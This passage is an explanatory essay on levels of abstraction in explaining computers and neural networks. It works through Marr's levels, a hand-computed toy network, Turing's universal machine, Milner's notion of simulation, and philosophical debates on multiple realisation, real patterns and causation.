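# Levels of abstraction in explaining computers and neural networks

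## What are the levels at which a computer or a neural network can be described?

A computing system has more than one correct description. An engineer can describe a laptop as billions of transistors switching on and off, a programmer can describe it as running a certain procedure, and its owner can describe it as playing chess. Each is a level of description, a way of describing a system with its own vocabulary. The descriptions are compatible, but researchers in computer science, neuroscience and philosophy have argued since at least the 1970s about which of them best explains what the system does.

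Artificial neural networks make that argument harder to settle. These programs get their behaviour from training on data instead of from steps a programmer wrote. The people who run a network can read every number inside it but often still cannot tell how it arrives at its answers.

### One comparison in a chess program

A chess program's task is to return a strong legal move for any position on the board. This description leaves open how the program finds the move. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for doing so. A classic chess algorithm lists the legal moves, considers the opponent's possible replies to each, scores the resulting positions, and picks the move whose worst outcome is best. To do this, the program compares the score of the move it is examining, say 45, with the best score so far, say 30, and keeps the higher one. That comparison can also be described at each lower level.

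A chess program's source code, the text that a programmer writes, might include the line `if (score > best) best = score;`, which keeps the highest score found so far. A compiler, which is another program, translates this line into machine instructions. These come from the small, fixed set of operations that a processor can carry out, such as loading a number from memory, comparing it with another, or jumping to a different instruction if the first was larger. None of these operations is specific to chess, and they use numbered places in memory instead of names like `best`.

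The processor compares the numbers using logic gates, small circuits that take in one or two bits (0s and 1s) and put out one. In binary, 45 is 101101 and 30 is 011110. A simple comparing circuit finds the leftmost place where the two numbers differ, which here is the first, and a gate at that place puts out a 1 because 45 has a 1 there and 30 has a 0. The gate consists of a few transistors, electrical switches in which the voltage at one terminal controls the current between two others. The level below the transistors is the physics of semiconductors.

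The textbook *Computer Engineering* separates levels by the language used to describe them. Each level has its own components, ways of combining them and laws of behaviour. A large circuit and the smaller circuits inside it are at the same level, because the same language describes both. There is no official number of levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* gives six, from the intention behind a piece of software down to its physical execution, while the University of Toronto's *Levels of a computer system* lists thirteen, ending in "electricity".

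In the encyclopedia's account, each level sets a job for the level beneath it, and there is usually more than one way to do the job. Many programs can carry out the same algorithm, and many chips can run the same program. (The reason has to do with universal machines, which can carry out any computation once someone supplies a description of it as a program.)

### A network small enough to check by hand

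A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, starts from the simple task of predicting the next token in a text. A token is a word, a part of a word or a symbol. The basic design of neural networks is old. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes a network as simple units joined by links, each with a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. A unit's activation is the number it produces while the network processes a particular input. It depends on the sum of the activations of the units that feed into it, each multiplied by the weight of its link. A layer is a group of units that compute their activations in one step.

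Here is a network with two inputs, two units in a middle layer and one output unit. With the inputs 45 and 30, the middle layer computes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}45\\ 30\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\cdot 45-1\cdot 30\\ 0\cdot 45+1\cdot 30\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}15\\ 30\end{pmatrix}.$$

The square block of four weights is a matrix, and the calculation is a matrix multiplication. For each row, it multiplies each weight by the matching input and adds the products. The middle layer then replaces any negative result with zero. Without a step like this, two successive multiplications would be equivalent to a single one, and extra layers would add nothing. Neither result is negative here, so the activations are 15 and 30. The output unit has weights 1 and 1, so the output is 15 + 30 = 45.

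With the inputs 20 and 30, the first sum is −10, which becomes 0, and the output is 0 + 30 = 30. For inputs like these, the network returns the larger of the two numbers, just as the line of code in the chess program does. A reader who saw only the network's six weights might take a while to notice this.

A person chose those six weights, but nobody chooses the weights in a language model. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that a model can have billions or even trillions of weights, which start as random numbers, and that a separate algorithm adjusts them after each attempt to predict a token, making the right answer slightly more likely. The finished model turns each token of a text into a list of numbers, passes the lists through many layers, and produces a score for every possible next token. Some layers also carry information from one position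 in the text to another.

The levels of a language model roughly correspond to those of the chess program. Below the level of the task, there may be a learned procedure for performing it. Griffiths and colleagues describe one that researchers found for completing sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Some components detect the name that occurs twice, others suppress it, and others copy a name from earlier in the text, so the model continues with "Mary". Small changes in syntax can break this procedure.

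The level below the procedure consists of the weights and activations, and the matrix multiplications that link them. The next level down is the number format. A computer has a limited number of bits for each number, so it has to round. Angelou (2025), in *three levels for large language model cognition*, gives the example of one third, which a common format stores as about 0.333333343. Rounding can also affect the small network above. A widely used 16-bit format cannot represent 2,049 and rounds it to 2,048, so on a chip that uses this format, the network returns 2,048 for the inputs 2,049 and 30. The lowest level is the chip, usually a graphics processing unit or something similar, which can do very many multiplications and additions at once.

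### Marr's three levels

The best-known scheme of levels comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision at MIT. *Vision* (Marr, 1982) distinguishes three levels. The computational level describes what problem a system solves and why that is the right problem. The algorithmic level describes how the system represents its inputs and outputs and what procedure it uses to get from one to the other. The implementation level describes how physical parts carry out that procedure.

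Marr used a cash register as one example. At the computational level, it adds prices, and addition is the right operation because shoppers expect the same total whatever order the cashier rings up the items. At the algorithmic level, it might add decimal digits from right to left, carrying ones. At the implementation level, it could use cogs or circuits. "Computational" is an awkward name for the top level because all three levels concern a computation, and "task level" is plainer.

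Each of the three levels can be divided further. The task level includes both what a customer wants (a program that plays good chess) and an exact specification (a legal move within ten seconds). The implementation level covers everything from gates to semiconductor physics. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that the cognitive scientists Allen Newell and John Anderson both wanted to split the algorithmic level into the algorithm and the architecture that executes it.

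Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, started with four levels. Basic components such as transistors and neurons were at the bottom, followed by "mechanisms" such as adders, multipliers and memories, then algorithms, and finally the theory of the computation. His example was the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. The mathematics is the same however the transform is computed, but the choice of algorithm depends partly on the available mechanisms. An engineer with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers would choose the algorithm known as the fast Fourier transform, while one with a laser and photographic plates would use an optical method. The levels are therefore only loosely independent.

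Marr's co-author Tomaso Poggio later added levels. In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, Poggio (2012) called any complete list arbitrary but proposed placing learning and evolution above the other levels, arguing that someone who knows how a system learns can rebuild its abilities without knowing what it has learned. A colleague, Keith Nishihara, replied that learning is better seen as having its own task, algorithm and mechanism. That reply fits neural networks well. Engineers wrote the training algorithm and understand it. The dispute is about whatever separate algorithm the trained network uses to produce an output.

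### Where does matrix multiplication belong?

Ku and colleagues remark that neural networks blur the line between the algorithmic and implementation levels. Disagreement among people who apply Marr's scheme to language models supports this. Ku and colleagues put weights and units at the implementation level. Angelou (2025), in a conference abstract, puts processors and memory there and counts the trained model itself as an algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, assign both the matrix multiplications and the hardware to implementation, whereas Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, treats matrix multiplication as an algorithmic description. Angelou concludes that the choice of where to draw the line needs an argument.

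Most of this confusion goes away once two meanings of "implementation" are separated. The first is the execution level, which consists of the physical chip and the elementary operations it performs, whatever program is running. The second is the matrix-level description, which gives a network's weights, its activations, and the multiplications and additions that link them. Marr's four-level scheme similarly separated multipliers from transistors, although his multipliers were devices and a network's multiplications are mathematical operations.

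The difference matters because the network and the chip can change separately. If we change the −1 in the small network to 1, the inputs 45 and 30 give 75 + 30 = 105, so the network no longer returns the larger number, even though the chip multiplies and adds exactly as before. With the original weights, the network still returns 45 (rounding aside) when it is run on another chip or worked out with pencil and paper. A matrix-level description is therefore specific to one network, whereas a description of the chip alone fits every network that could run on it.

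People often confuse the two when they dismiss a language model as "just matrix multiplication". Shevlin responds to people who use this dismissal to rule out any psychological description of a model. He argues that Marr's levels complement one another, so a complete account at one level does not make another redundant. This is correct, but it does not establish that any particular higher-level description is true, and Shevlin does not claim that it does.

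### What counts as explaining an output

To explain an output is to answer a "why" question about it, and the same question can have different meanings. "Why did the program move the knight?" might be a request for the steps that led from this position to this move. It might also mean "why the knight and not the bishop?", and the answer would then say what would have had to be different for the program to move the bishop. Or the questioner could be asking why the program tends to move its knights early in general. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that what needs explaining about neural networks is mostly general in this way, namely how a network handles inputs that were not in its training data.

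A computation can always be explained by listing its steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a record of the whole computation, from input to output, the "straightforward explanation". For the inputs 45 and 30 in the small network, the record is 15, 30, 45. This record amounts to a formal proof that the input gives the output, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard it as usually a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. For example, the record for 45 and 30 doesn't help with the inputs 20 and 30.

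How much detail an explanation needs also depends on its use. Someone who has to guarantee that a system is safe needs a more exact account than someone who wants to nudge its behaviour. Comparing levels therefore requires explicit standards. The companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) collects more than a dozen from the philosophy of science and defines each. Four standards based on that list are the most useful for comparing levels: accuracy, brevity, prediction of new cases, and control.

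The small network can be described at three levels. At the task level, it returns the larger of two numbers. At the algorithmic level, it starts with the second number and adds the amount, if any, by which the first exceeds it. At the matrix level, it consists of the six weights and the rule about negative numbers.

**Accuracy** is how well an explanation fits what has already been observed, formally the probability of the observed data if the explanation is true. For the inputs −3 and −5, the larger number is −3, and the algorithmic description also gives −3, but the network outputs 2 because its middle layer turns −5 into 0. Only the matrix-level description gives 2. For the input 2,049, even the matrix-level description is wrong unless it includes the number format.

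**Brevity** is measured by the length of the explanation in bits, given what its audience already knows. "Returns the larger number" is short because everybody already has the idea of "larger". An explanation like this is only a little shorter than a list of the weights when a network has six of them, but it could be far shorter when a network has a trillion, provided that a short description exists.

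**Prediction of new cases** is the probability that an explanation gives to data nobody had when they came up with it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this fruitfulness and compare it to testing a model on data held back from training. A complete set of weights does very well in one sense, since anyone who redoes the arithmetic gets the right output for any input. Quanta Magazine wishes its readers "good luck" with using a model's numbers to predict its response to a new prompt, which is fair if they only read the numbers, but a computer can calculate the response from them. Any comparison of levels on this standard must therefore specify how much calculation the predictor may do.

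**Control** is success in predicting what changes when an internal quantity is set to a chosen value, which is called an intervention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have no single entry for it. It combines their requirement that an explanation trace causes step by step with their interest in whether the explanation is useful in practice. If we give the small network 45 and 30 again but force the first middle activation from 15 down to 5, the output becomes 35. We can't predict this from the task-level description, which includes nothing inside the network. We can predict it from the algorithmic description, in which that activation holds the excess of the first number over the second, so the output should be 30 plus the activation's new value. A rival algorithm, "compare the two numbers and copy the larger", gives the same outputs as the true one for all ordinary inputs, but it could never produce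 35 from 45 and 30.

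## Why can different machines run the same program?

Different machines can run the same program because a program is data. A machine with fixed rules can read a description of another machine and carry out that machine's steps. The British mathematician Alan Turing proved this before anyone had built a general-purpose computer.

### Turing's universal machine

Turing was working on a question in logic that called for an exact definition of an "effective procedure", one that somebody could follow mechanically (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Turing Machines*). In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), he supplied one by comparing a person working out a number to a simple machine. The machine has a paper tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. It scans one square at a time and is always in one of a limited number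 of states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a table of rules gives the symbol to print, the direction to move (if any) and the next state.

One of Turing's first example machines prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever, with a blank square after each. It has four rules. One of them is "in state 1, on a blank square, print 0, move right and go to state 2", which Turing abbreviated to DADDCRDAA. DA means state 1, D a blank, DC the symbol 0, R a move to the right, and DAA state 2. Turing wrote the four rules one after another in a single line, then replaced each letter with a digit to get a 47-digit number that describes the whole machine.

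The universal machine starts with a description like this at the beginning of its tape. After it, the universal machine writes a series of snapshots of the machine it is copying. Each snapshot gives that machine's tape, its state and the square it is scanning. A fixed cycle produces each new snapshot from the last:

1. Mark the state and the scanned symbol in the latest snapshot.
2. Go through the rules in the description until one matches that state and symbol.
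3. Mark what the matching rule prints, where it moves and which state comes next.
4. If the rule prints a 0 or a 1, print that figure as output.
5. Write the next snapshot, with the rule's changes made, and start again.

The universal machine's own table of rules stays the same, and we only have to put a different description on the tape to change its behaviour. Turing arrived at the design by imagining a machine with its own rules written inside it, and then supposing that someone could replace those rules with others.

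By 1950 there were electronic computers that worked this way. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gives the example of an instruction written as the number 6809430217, which tells a computer to add the number in position 6809 of its memory to the one in position 4302. The last two digits, 17, stand for "add". The basic operations differed between machines. Some could multiply two ten-digit numbers in one operation, while others could do little more than write down a 0. Turing concluded that, "considerations of speed apart", nobody needs to design a new machine for each new kind of computation if the existing one has enough memory.

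The same paper applies this to Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design for a computer made of wheels and cards. Babbage never finished it, and it would have been about 100 times slower than the Manchester computer of Turing's time. But it could have carried out the same computations, so Turing argued that electricity has no theoretical importance for computing.

### Interpreters, emulators and virtual machines

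Much everyday software works like the universal machine. An interpreter reads another program and carries out its instructions one by one. An emulator does this for the instructions of a different machine, which is how a laptop can run games written for a 1980s console. A virtual machine is a software copy of a whole computer. It is faster than an emulator because the real processor carries out most of the copy's instructions directly. The controlling software takes over only for instructions that could affect the rest of the computer, such as those that change the amount of memory in use.

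When a compiler translates one program for two different chips, the chips execute different instructions, so we need to say in what sense they run the same program.

### What does it mean for one machine to simulate another?

The computer scientist Robin Milner gave an answer in a handwritten memo from 1970. *where simulation came from* (2025) describes the memo's rediscovery in an Oxford archive. Milner observed that programmers often store data in an awkward form for speed but still think about it in a more natural form. For example, a program might move individual characters between numbered places in memory while its author thinks of it as replacing every "o" in "foo" with "bar". Milner proposed that the real program simulates an ideal program that nobody wrote.

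To make this exact, let $f$ be the function that takes each state of the machine to its next state, and let $g$ do the same for the program. A simulation is a map $h$ from machine states to program states such that, for every state $m$ that the machine can reach,

$$h(f(m)) = g(h(m)).$$

On the left, we run the machine for one step and then use the map to read off the program's state. On the right, we read off the program's state first and then take one step of the program. The map is a simulation if both sides always give the same program state. A machine usually takes several steps for each step of the program. In that case, the condition applies only at certain checkpoints, and $f$ covers everything the machine does between one checkpoint and the next.

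If the condition holds for one step, it holds for a run of any length. For two steps, $h(f(f(m))) = g(h(f(m))) = g(g(h(m)))$, and so on. This makes simulation useful for proving that software works, because if the ideal program always gives the right answer, the real one does too. Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, studied when such maps exist between a detailed specification and a simpler one. Engineers have used the same idea to verify seL4, the core of an operating system.

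The map leaves out detail because it can send many machine states to one program state. In *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs*, Milner (1971) grouped programs that simulate each other, even if they arrange their data or control the order of their steps differently. He regarded each group as an approximation to an algorithm.

### Euclid's algorithm on two chips

Euclid's algorithm finds the largest whole number that divides two others exactly. It repeatedly replaces the pair $(a, b)$ with $(b, r)$, where $r$ is the remainder from dividing $a$ by $b$, until the second number is 0. The first number is then the answer. Starting from (18, 12), it goes to (12, 6) and then (6, 0), so the answer is 6.

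Suppose that one chip has an instruction for finding remainders. With the two numbers in memory places called x and y, and a spare place called t, its program could be:

```
1  if y = 0, stop
2  t = remainder of x divided by y
3  x = y
4  y = t
5  go to 1
```

Another chip can subtract but has no remainder instruction. It has to subtract y from x repeatedly until what is left is smaller than y:

```
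1  if y = 0, stop
2  if x < y, go to 5
3  x = x - y
4  go to 2
5  t = x
6  x = y
7  y = t
8  go to 1
```

The checkpoints are the moments when a chip is about to execute line 1. The map uses only the values of x and y at those moments.

| | Chip with a remainder instruction | Chip that can only subtract |
|---|---|---|
| **Checkpoint** | **(18, 12)** | **(18, 12)** |
| Lines executed | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
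| Changes | t = 6, x = 12, y = 6 | x = 6, t = 6, x = 12, y = 6 |
| **Checkpoint** | **(12, 6)** | **(12, 6)** |
| Lines executed | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 2, 3, 4, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Changes | t = 0, x = 6, y = 0 | x = 6, x = 0, t = 0, x = 6, y = 0 |
| **Checkpoint** | **(6, 0)** | **(6, 0)** |
| Lines executed | 1 (stop) | 1 (stop) |

The remainder chip executes 11 instructions and the other chip 22, but they pass through the same three checkpoints. Repeated subtraction always leaves the remainder, so the simulation condition holds for 18 and 12 and for every other pair of positive whole numbers that fits in the chip's memory.

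Whether two machines run the same program therefore depends on the map used to compare them. If the map recorded x and y after every instruction, the two chips would no longer match, because the subtracting chip passes through (6, 12), a state the other chip never reaches.

RISC-V is a published standard for the instructions that a processor accepts. Its basic set has only 40 instructions, but according to Five EmbedDev's *RV32I Base Integer Instruction Set, Version 2.1* (2018), these are enough to emulate almost any of the standard's optional extensions. RISC-V's *M Extension* (2024) adds instructions for multiplication, division and remainders. These are separate from the basic set so that makers of simple chips can leave them out.

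### The argument from different chips

Suppose we also write a program for the smallest number that both inputs divide exactly. For 18 and 12 this is 36. Both chips return 6 when they run Euclid's algorithm and 36 when they run the new program. This suggests an argument about what explains the output:

1. If we keep the program and the input the same but change to another chip that runs the program correctly, the output stays the same.
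2. If we keep the chip and the input the same but change the program, the output can change.
3. To explain why the output is one thing and not another, we have to cite something that makes a difference to it.
4. So the program explains why the output is 6 and not 36, and the choice of chip does not.

In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about a computer that executes c = a + b. The value of c depends on a and b but not on details such as the spin of the electrons in the transistors. They call a higher level "causally closed" when setting its variables is enough to determine other variables at that level. They treat any system with such a level as running software, though they acknowledge that causal closure might be necessary but not sufficient for software.

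Premise 1 is close to true by definition, because if a chip gave a different output, we would say it wasn't running the program correctly. Devices as different as a modern processor and a set of brass wheels can all meet the simulation condition, and that is not true by definition. Premise 3 restricts the argument to one kind of "why" question. Explaining how the electrical signals for "6" arose in a particular chip does require describing the chip.

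The argument also doesn't show that the algorithm is the best level. A cruder program could try 12, 11, 10 and so on until it reached a number that divides both inputs. It would also return 6, so replacing Euclid's algorithm with this one doesn't change the output. By premise 3, then, only the problem the program solves matters, and which problem it solves is a task-level fact.

The algorithm matters when we want to control a chip. If we stop either chip at the checkpoint (12, 6) and change the 6 to a 5, we can predict from Euclid's algorithm that the chip will go through (5, 2), (2, 1) and (1, 0) and return 1. Both chips do this. As with the small network, we couldn't have predicted this from the task-level description.

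### Putnam and Fodor on multiple realisation

Philosophers call it multiple realisation when physically different systems carry out the same higher-level process. In *The nature of mental states* (first published in 1967), Putnam (1975) used this idea to argue that pain is probably not a physical or chemical state of the brain. He proposed that pain is a functional state, defined by a table like Turing's. For each state and each set of sensory inputs, the table gives the probabilities of the next state and of the organism's actions, without specifying what the states are made of.

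The theory that pain is a brain state requires one physical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all share when they are in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could have. Putnam allowed that such a state might exist, since octopuses and mammals separately evolved very similar eyes. But the theory has to work for every psychological state, so it would fail if, for example, hunger were physically different in an octopus and a mammal. Putnam also argued that similar behaviour in two systems is some reason to think they are organised alike, but a much weaker reason to think they are alike in physical detail.

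Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to whole sciences. Under Gresham's law in economics, bad money drives out good, because people spend the coins with less valuable metal and keep the others. Every payment is a physical event, but people can pay with strings of shells, banknotes or signed cheques. A physical description that covered all payments would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list joined by "or". Fodor doubted that such a list could appear in a law of physics. For example, it is a law that friction causes heat, and another that sunlight makes green plants produce carbohydrates, but it isn't a law that either friction or sunlight on green plants causes either heat or carbohydrates.

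A physical description of everything that could run Euclid's algorithm would be an open-ended list of chips, wheels and people with pencils, but the description "replaces $(a, b)$ with $(b, r)$" covers them all. Fodor took such cases to show that higher-level sciences describe real patterns that physics has no terms for. Other philosophers have disputed this argument, including Sober in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*.

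### Where the argument stops

The argument from different chips applies to a program's outputs, but not to its speed or energy use, which depend heavily on the chip. For the inputs 1,000 and 1, the remainder chip above finishes after 6 instructions, while the subtracting chip needs 3,007. Sometimes speed also affects the output. If a chess program has ten seconds to choose a move, a faster chip lets it examine more positions, so it may choose a different move.

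Faults are another exception. If a damaged circuit makes a chip return 5 for 18 and 12, the explanation is in the circuit. Fodor expected higher-level laws in general to have exceptions that a lower-level science explains.

Universality also shows only that a machine can run a program, not that it is running it. For example, a laptop that can play chess may be showing a film. Turing noted in 1950 that a universal machine needs a new program for each machine it is to mimic, so we can't infer from its universality which program it has now. Finding some description of the machine that fits the program isn't enough either, because, as Putnam remarked, everything is an automaton under some description.

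For example, a counter that shows 1, 2, 3 seems to run Euclid's algorithm if we let 1 stand for (18, 12), 2 for (12, 6) and 3 for (6, 0). But for the inputs 20 and 8, the algorithm goes through (20, 8), (8, 4) and (4, 0), while the counter still shows 1, 2, 3. Unlike on the two chips, where one map works for all inputs, we would need a new map for every input, and we would have to run Euclid's algorithm ourselves to write it.

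## What does a complete low-level account leave out?

Within a single run of one machine, each transistor switches because of the voltages on it, so a full record of the switching traces every step from input to output. A critic can therefore accept the argument from different chips, which compares machines, and still say that physics determines everything that happens in that run. Most philosophers who favour higher levels agree, but they argue that the record leaves certain questions unanswered, and they have invented simple examples to show which ones.

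### The square peg

In *Philosophy and our Mental Life* (1975), Putnam imagined a wooden board with two holes, a circle one inch across and a square one inch on each side. A cubical peg that measures 15/16 of an inch goes through the square hole but not the round one. Geometry explains why. The side of the peg is shorter than the side of the square hole, but the diagonal of its face is about 1.33 inches, which is too long for the circle. (We also have to assume that the peg and the board are rigid.)

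A physicist with enough computing power could start instead from the position of every atom and calculate every path the peg might take. Some paths would lead through the square hole and none through the round one. Putnam accepted that such a deduction might be possible but denied that it would explain anything, because an explanation has to bring out the relevant features and the deduction obscures them. The calculation is correct for the wooden peg, but it doesn't show that a steel peg of the same size would behave the same way.

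In *Putnam on reductionism*, Lugg replied to an earlier version of the argument. Lugg pointed out that someone could count every deduction as an explanation and say only that some explanations are more revealing than others. Lugg also argued that the deduction alone is enough for reductionism, the view that the laws of higher-level sciences follow from those of physics. I think Lugg is right that the peg example doesn't refute reductionism. But the question here is which description explains best, and calling one explanation more revealing than another already answers it.

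### The domino computer

In *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter imagined a computer made of dominoes. Each domino has a spring that stands it up again shortly after it falls, so chains of dominoes can carry signals, split, join and run in loops. The network tests whether a number is prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and itself. To test 641, someone lines up 641 dominoes in a reserved place and tips over the first domino in the network. One loop tests whether 2 divides the number, another tests 3, and so on. If any loop finds a divisor, a particular line of dominoes falls.

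For 641, that line stays up. An onlooker points at one of its dominoes and asks why it never falls. "Because the domino before it never falls" is true, but it raises the same question about the previous domino. Hofstadter prefers the answer "because 641 is prime". Extending the low-level answer to every domino in the network would give a complete account of the run, but that account still wouldn't show that the same domino will stay up for 643, which is also prime, and fall for 642.

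Hofstadter's answer assumes that the network tests for primes. Suppose the builder had made loops only for 2, 3 and 5. The domino would still stay up for 641, but it would also stay up for 49, which is 7 × 7. The best explanation would then be that 641 isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The run with 641 ends the same way in both networks, so the onlooker has to try other numbers or look at the loops to find out which explanation is true. Low-level detail can therefore be evidence for a higher-level explanation even when it is a poor explanation itself.

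### The two black boxes

In *Two Black Boxes* (1992), the philosopher Daniel Dennett tells a story about scientists who have a complete low-level account and are still puzzled. He also included the story in his 1995 book *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*.

A copper wire connects two large boxes. Box A has two buttons, and box B has a red, a green and an amber light. Button *a* makes the red light flash and button *b* makes the green light flash, with about one exception in a billion trials. Each press sends 10,000 bits down the wire, almost never in the same sequence twice. Box B contains an ordinary computer, and scientists can trace every step from an incoming sequence to a flash. But they can't work out what the "red" sequences have in common. If they change a single bit in a "red" sequence, the amber light nearly always comes on. They can find out what a new sequence will do only by running box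 B's program on it.

Then the two programmers who built the boxes explain how they work. Each box has its own large database of facts and a program that draws conclusions from them. Button *a* makes box A choose a statement that is true according to its database and send it in English, coded as bits. Button *b* makes it send a false one. Box B checks the sentence against its own database and flashes red for true, green for false and amber for anything that isn't a proper English sentence. Once the scientists know this, they can turn on the red light by sending box B a true sentence, such as "Houses are bigger than peanuts".

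The scientists had traced each flash correctly, but they had missed that the boxes agree because both databases consist mostly of truths about the same world. Knowing this, we can also predict that button *a* would not reliably turn on the red light if the builder of box B had filled its database with falsehoods.

The databases contain some mistakes, so Dennett suggests describing a red sequence as something closer to "a fairly short English sentence that box B counts as true" rather than simply as "true". He accepts that there must also be a description purely in terms of bits, since box B is a machine for sorting bits. But he thinks it would be inscrutable, and useless to anyone who wanted to write a new red sequence.

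Sober objects to arguments that higher-level sciences "capture patterns" that lower-level ones miss. He says these arguments are beside the point, because physics might be able to explain a fact that it can't conveniently describe. The objection is weaker here, because the regularity that puzzles the scientists is easy to describe in physical terms as a particular light flashing when someone presses a particular button. A reductionist could go through every possible state of the two computers and check that nearly all of them produce the right light. That would prove the regularity, but it would leave the agreement between the boxes looking like an enormous coincidence.

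### When is a pattern real?

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, proposed a test for whether a pattern is real. The pattern must allow a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every item. His examples are pictures with ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, so the rows together form five black bars. A program then changes some of the dots at random.

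Listing every dot takes 900 bits. One can instead write "five bars" and list the exceptions. If the program has flipped 1% of the dots, the best possible code needs an average of about 73 bits for the exceptions. At 25% it needs about 730 bits. At 50% it needs 900, as many as the full list, so by this test the bars are no longer a real pattern. The full list is right about every dot, but if the picture is part of a larger one, only someone who has noticed the bars can make a sensible guess about the dots just outside it.

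Dennett's larger example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. If exactly two of a cell's eight neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next step. Otherwise it is off. These cells can form a universal machine, so a large enough grid could play chess. One design for such a machine, which can also copy itself, needs about ten trillion cells. At one millimetre per cell, the screen would be three kilometres wide.

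The rule predicts every cell perfectly, but someone who realises that the grid is playing chess can predict its next move by thinking about chess, instead of updating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. This is riskier, since the program might play badly or stray cells might drift in and break the machine. Dennett concedes that at lower levels we can predict more of what we have to treat as noise at higher levels. Higher-level predictions take far less calculation, though this would not matter to a predictor with unlimited time.

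Dennett's test also doesn't always pick out a single best description. One person might use a simple pattern that is often wrong, and another a complicated pattern that is wrong less often. Both could make money by betting on their predictions, and he thinks there may be no further fact about which pattern is the real one.

### Causes that fit their effects

Stephen Yablo's paper *Mental Causation* (1992) offers a general principle that fits these examples. Yablo calls a cause **proportional** to its effect if it is specific enough to bring the effect about but includes no detail that the effect didn't require. For example, a pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck at red things, and she pecks at a scarlet triangle. The proportional cause is that the triangle was red. The fact that it was scarlet was enough to make her peck, but is too specific because she would also have pecked if it had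 been crimson, while the fact that it was coloured is too general because she ignores blue.

The philosopher James Woodward has a related idea, **conditional irrelevance**. Low-level facts are conditionally irrelevant to an effect, given certain higher-level facts, if changing them makes no difference to the effect as long as the higher-level facts stay the same. If we keep the peg rigid and 15/16 of an inch wide, we can rearrange its atoms however we like, and it will still go through only the square hole. The atoms do matter, because they determine the peg's size and rigidity, but once we know those, further facts about the atoms don't help explain which hole the peg goes through.

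Whether a detail is relevant depends on the effect being explained. Wood and steel pegs make different sounds when they drop through the hole, so an explanation of the sound has to include the material.

Both ideas refine the premise, used in the argument from different chips, that an explanation has to cite something that makes a difference. Geiger, Harding and Icard take the same approach to computation in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). They also expect an explanation to answer questions about what would happen if things were different, and to allow some control, at least in principle.

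Proportionality isn't enough to make one explanation better than another, though. Suppose that Sophie also pecks whenever someone tickles her chin. "She saw red or someone tickled her" then fits the pecking better than "she saw red", because it covers all the cases in which she pecks, but it is a worse explanation of why she pecked at the triangle. Laura Franklin-Hall has raised this kind of objection against Woodward's approach. To answer it, a defender of proportionality needs some independent limit on which properties can count as causes.

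### Does the lower level do all the work?

Dennett devised the black boxes in 1990 to reply to a talk by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who argued that higher-level properties cause nothing that their physical basis doesn't already cause. Suppose a chip stores the number 6 as a pattern of voltages, and then prints "6". The voltages are enough to cause the printing. If "storing a 6" is something more than the voltages, then either it does nothing or the printing has two sufficient causes, like the death of a man hit by two fatal bullets at once. It would be strange if every event in a computer had two sufficient causes. Kim concluded that a higher-level property has causal power only if we can identify it, in each case, with its physical basis.

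One common reply to Kim's argument is that it proves too much. If voltages leave nothing for stored numbers to cause, then electrons would seem to leave nothing for voltages to cause, and so on at each lower level. Kim answered that a whole object can have powers that none of its parts has. For example, a ten-kilogram table can crush something that no single atom in it could. His argument concerns two properties of the same object, such as a chip's voltages and the number it stores, rather than an object and its parts.

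A better reply is to question the idea that if one thing causes an effect, nothing else can. If a cause is something that makes a difference to the effect, then the triangle's being red and its being scarlet can both be causes, and so can the number and the voltages. Changing the voltages slightly while the chip still stores a 6 doesn't affect the printing, but storing a 5 instead does. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett similarly argues that anyone who finds a reliable predictive pattern has found a causal power. A "Free Lunch" sign draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and its meaning predicts this better than its colour or typeface.

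In *Going loopy over consciousness*, a Physics World review of Hofstadter's book, the reviewer sees "no escape" from the argument about 641 but complains that Hofstadter later disowns it on the grounds that physical law alone determines what matter does. The reviewer answers that physical laws don't push anything either, because they are only predictions and explanations. That seems right. "Because 641 is prime" isn't a claim about what pushed the domino, so it can be the best explanation even if Kim is correct about pushing.

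Kim also argued directly against multiple realisation. Jade is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so tests on jadeite alone give us little reason to expect the same results from nephrite. If pain is physically different in different species, studying it in one may similarly tell us little about the others. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, finds Kim's criticism of multiple realisation persuasive but argues that much of the case against reductionism survives it. The problem is easily answered for computers, because engineers design and test chips to follow the same instructions, so a program's success on one chip is good evidence that it will work on the next. We have no such assurance about brains, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, the wider debate has no end in sight after more than fifty years.

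### Is more detail deeper?

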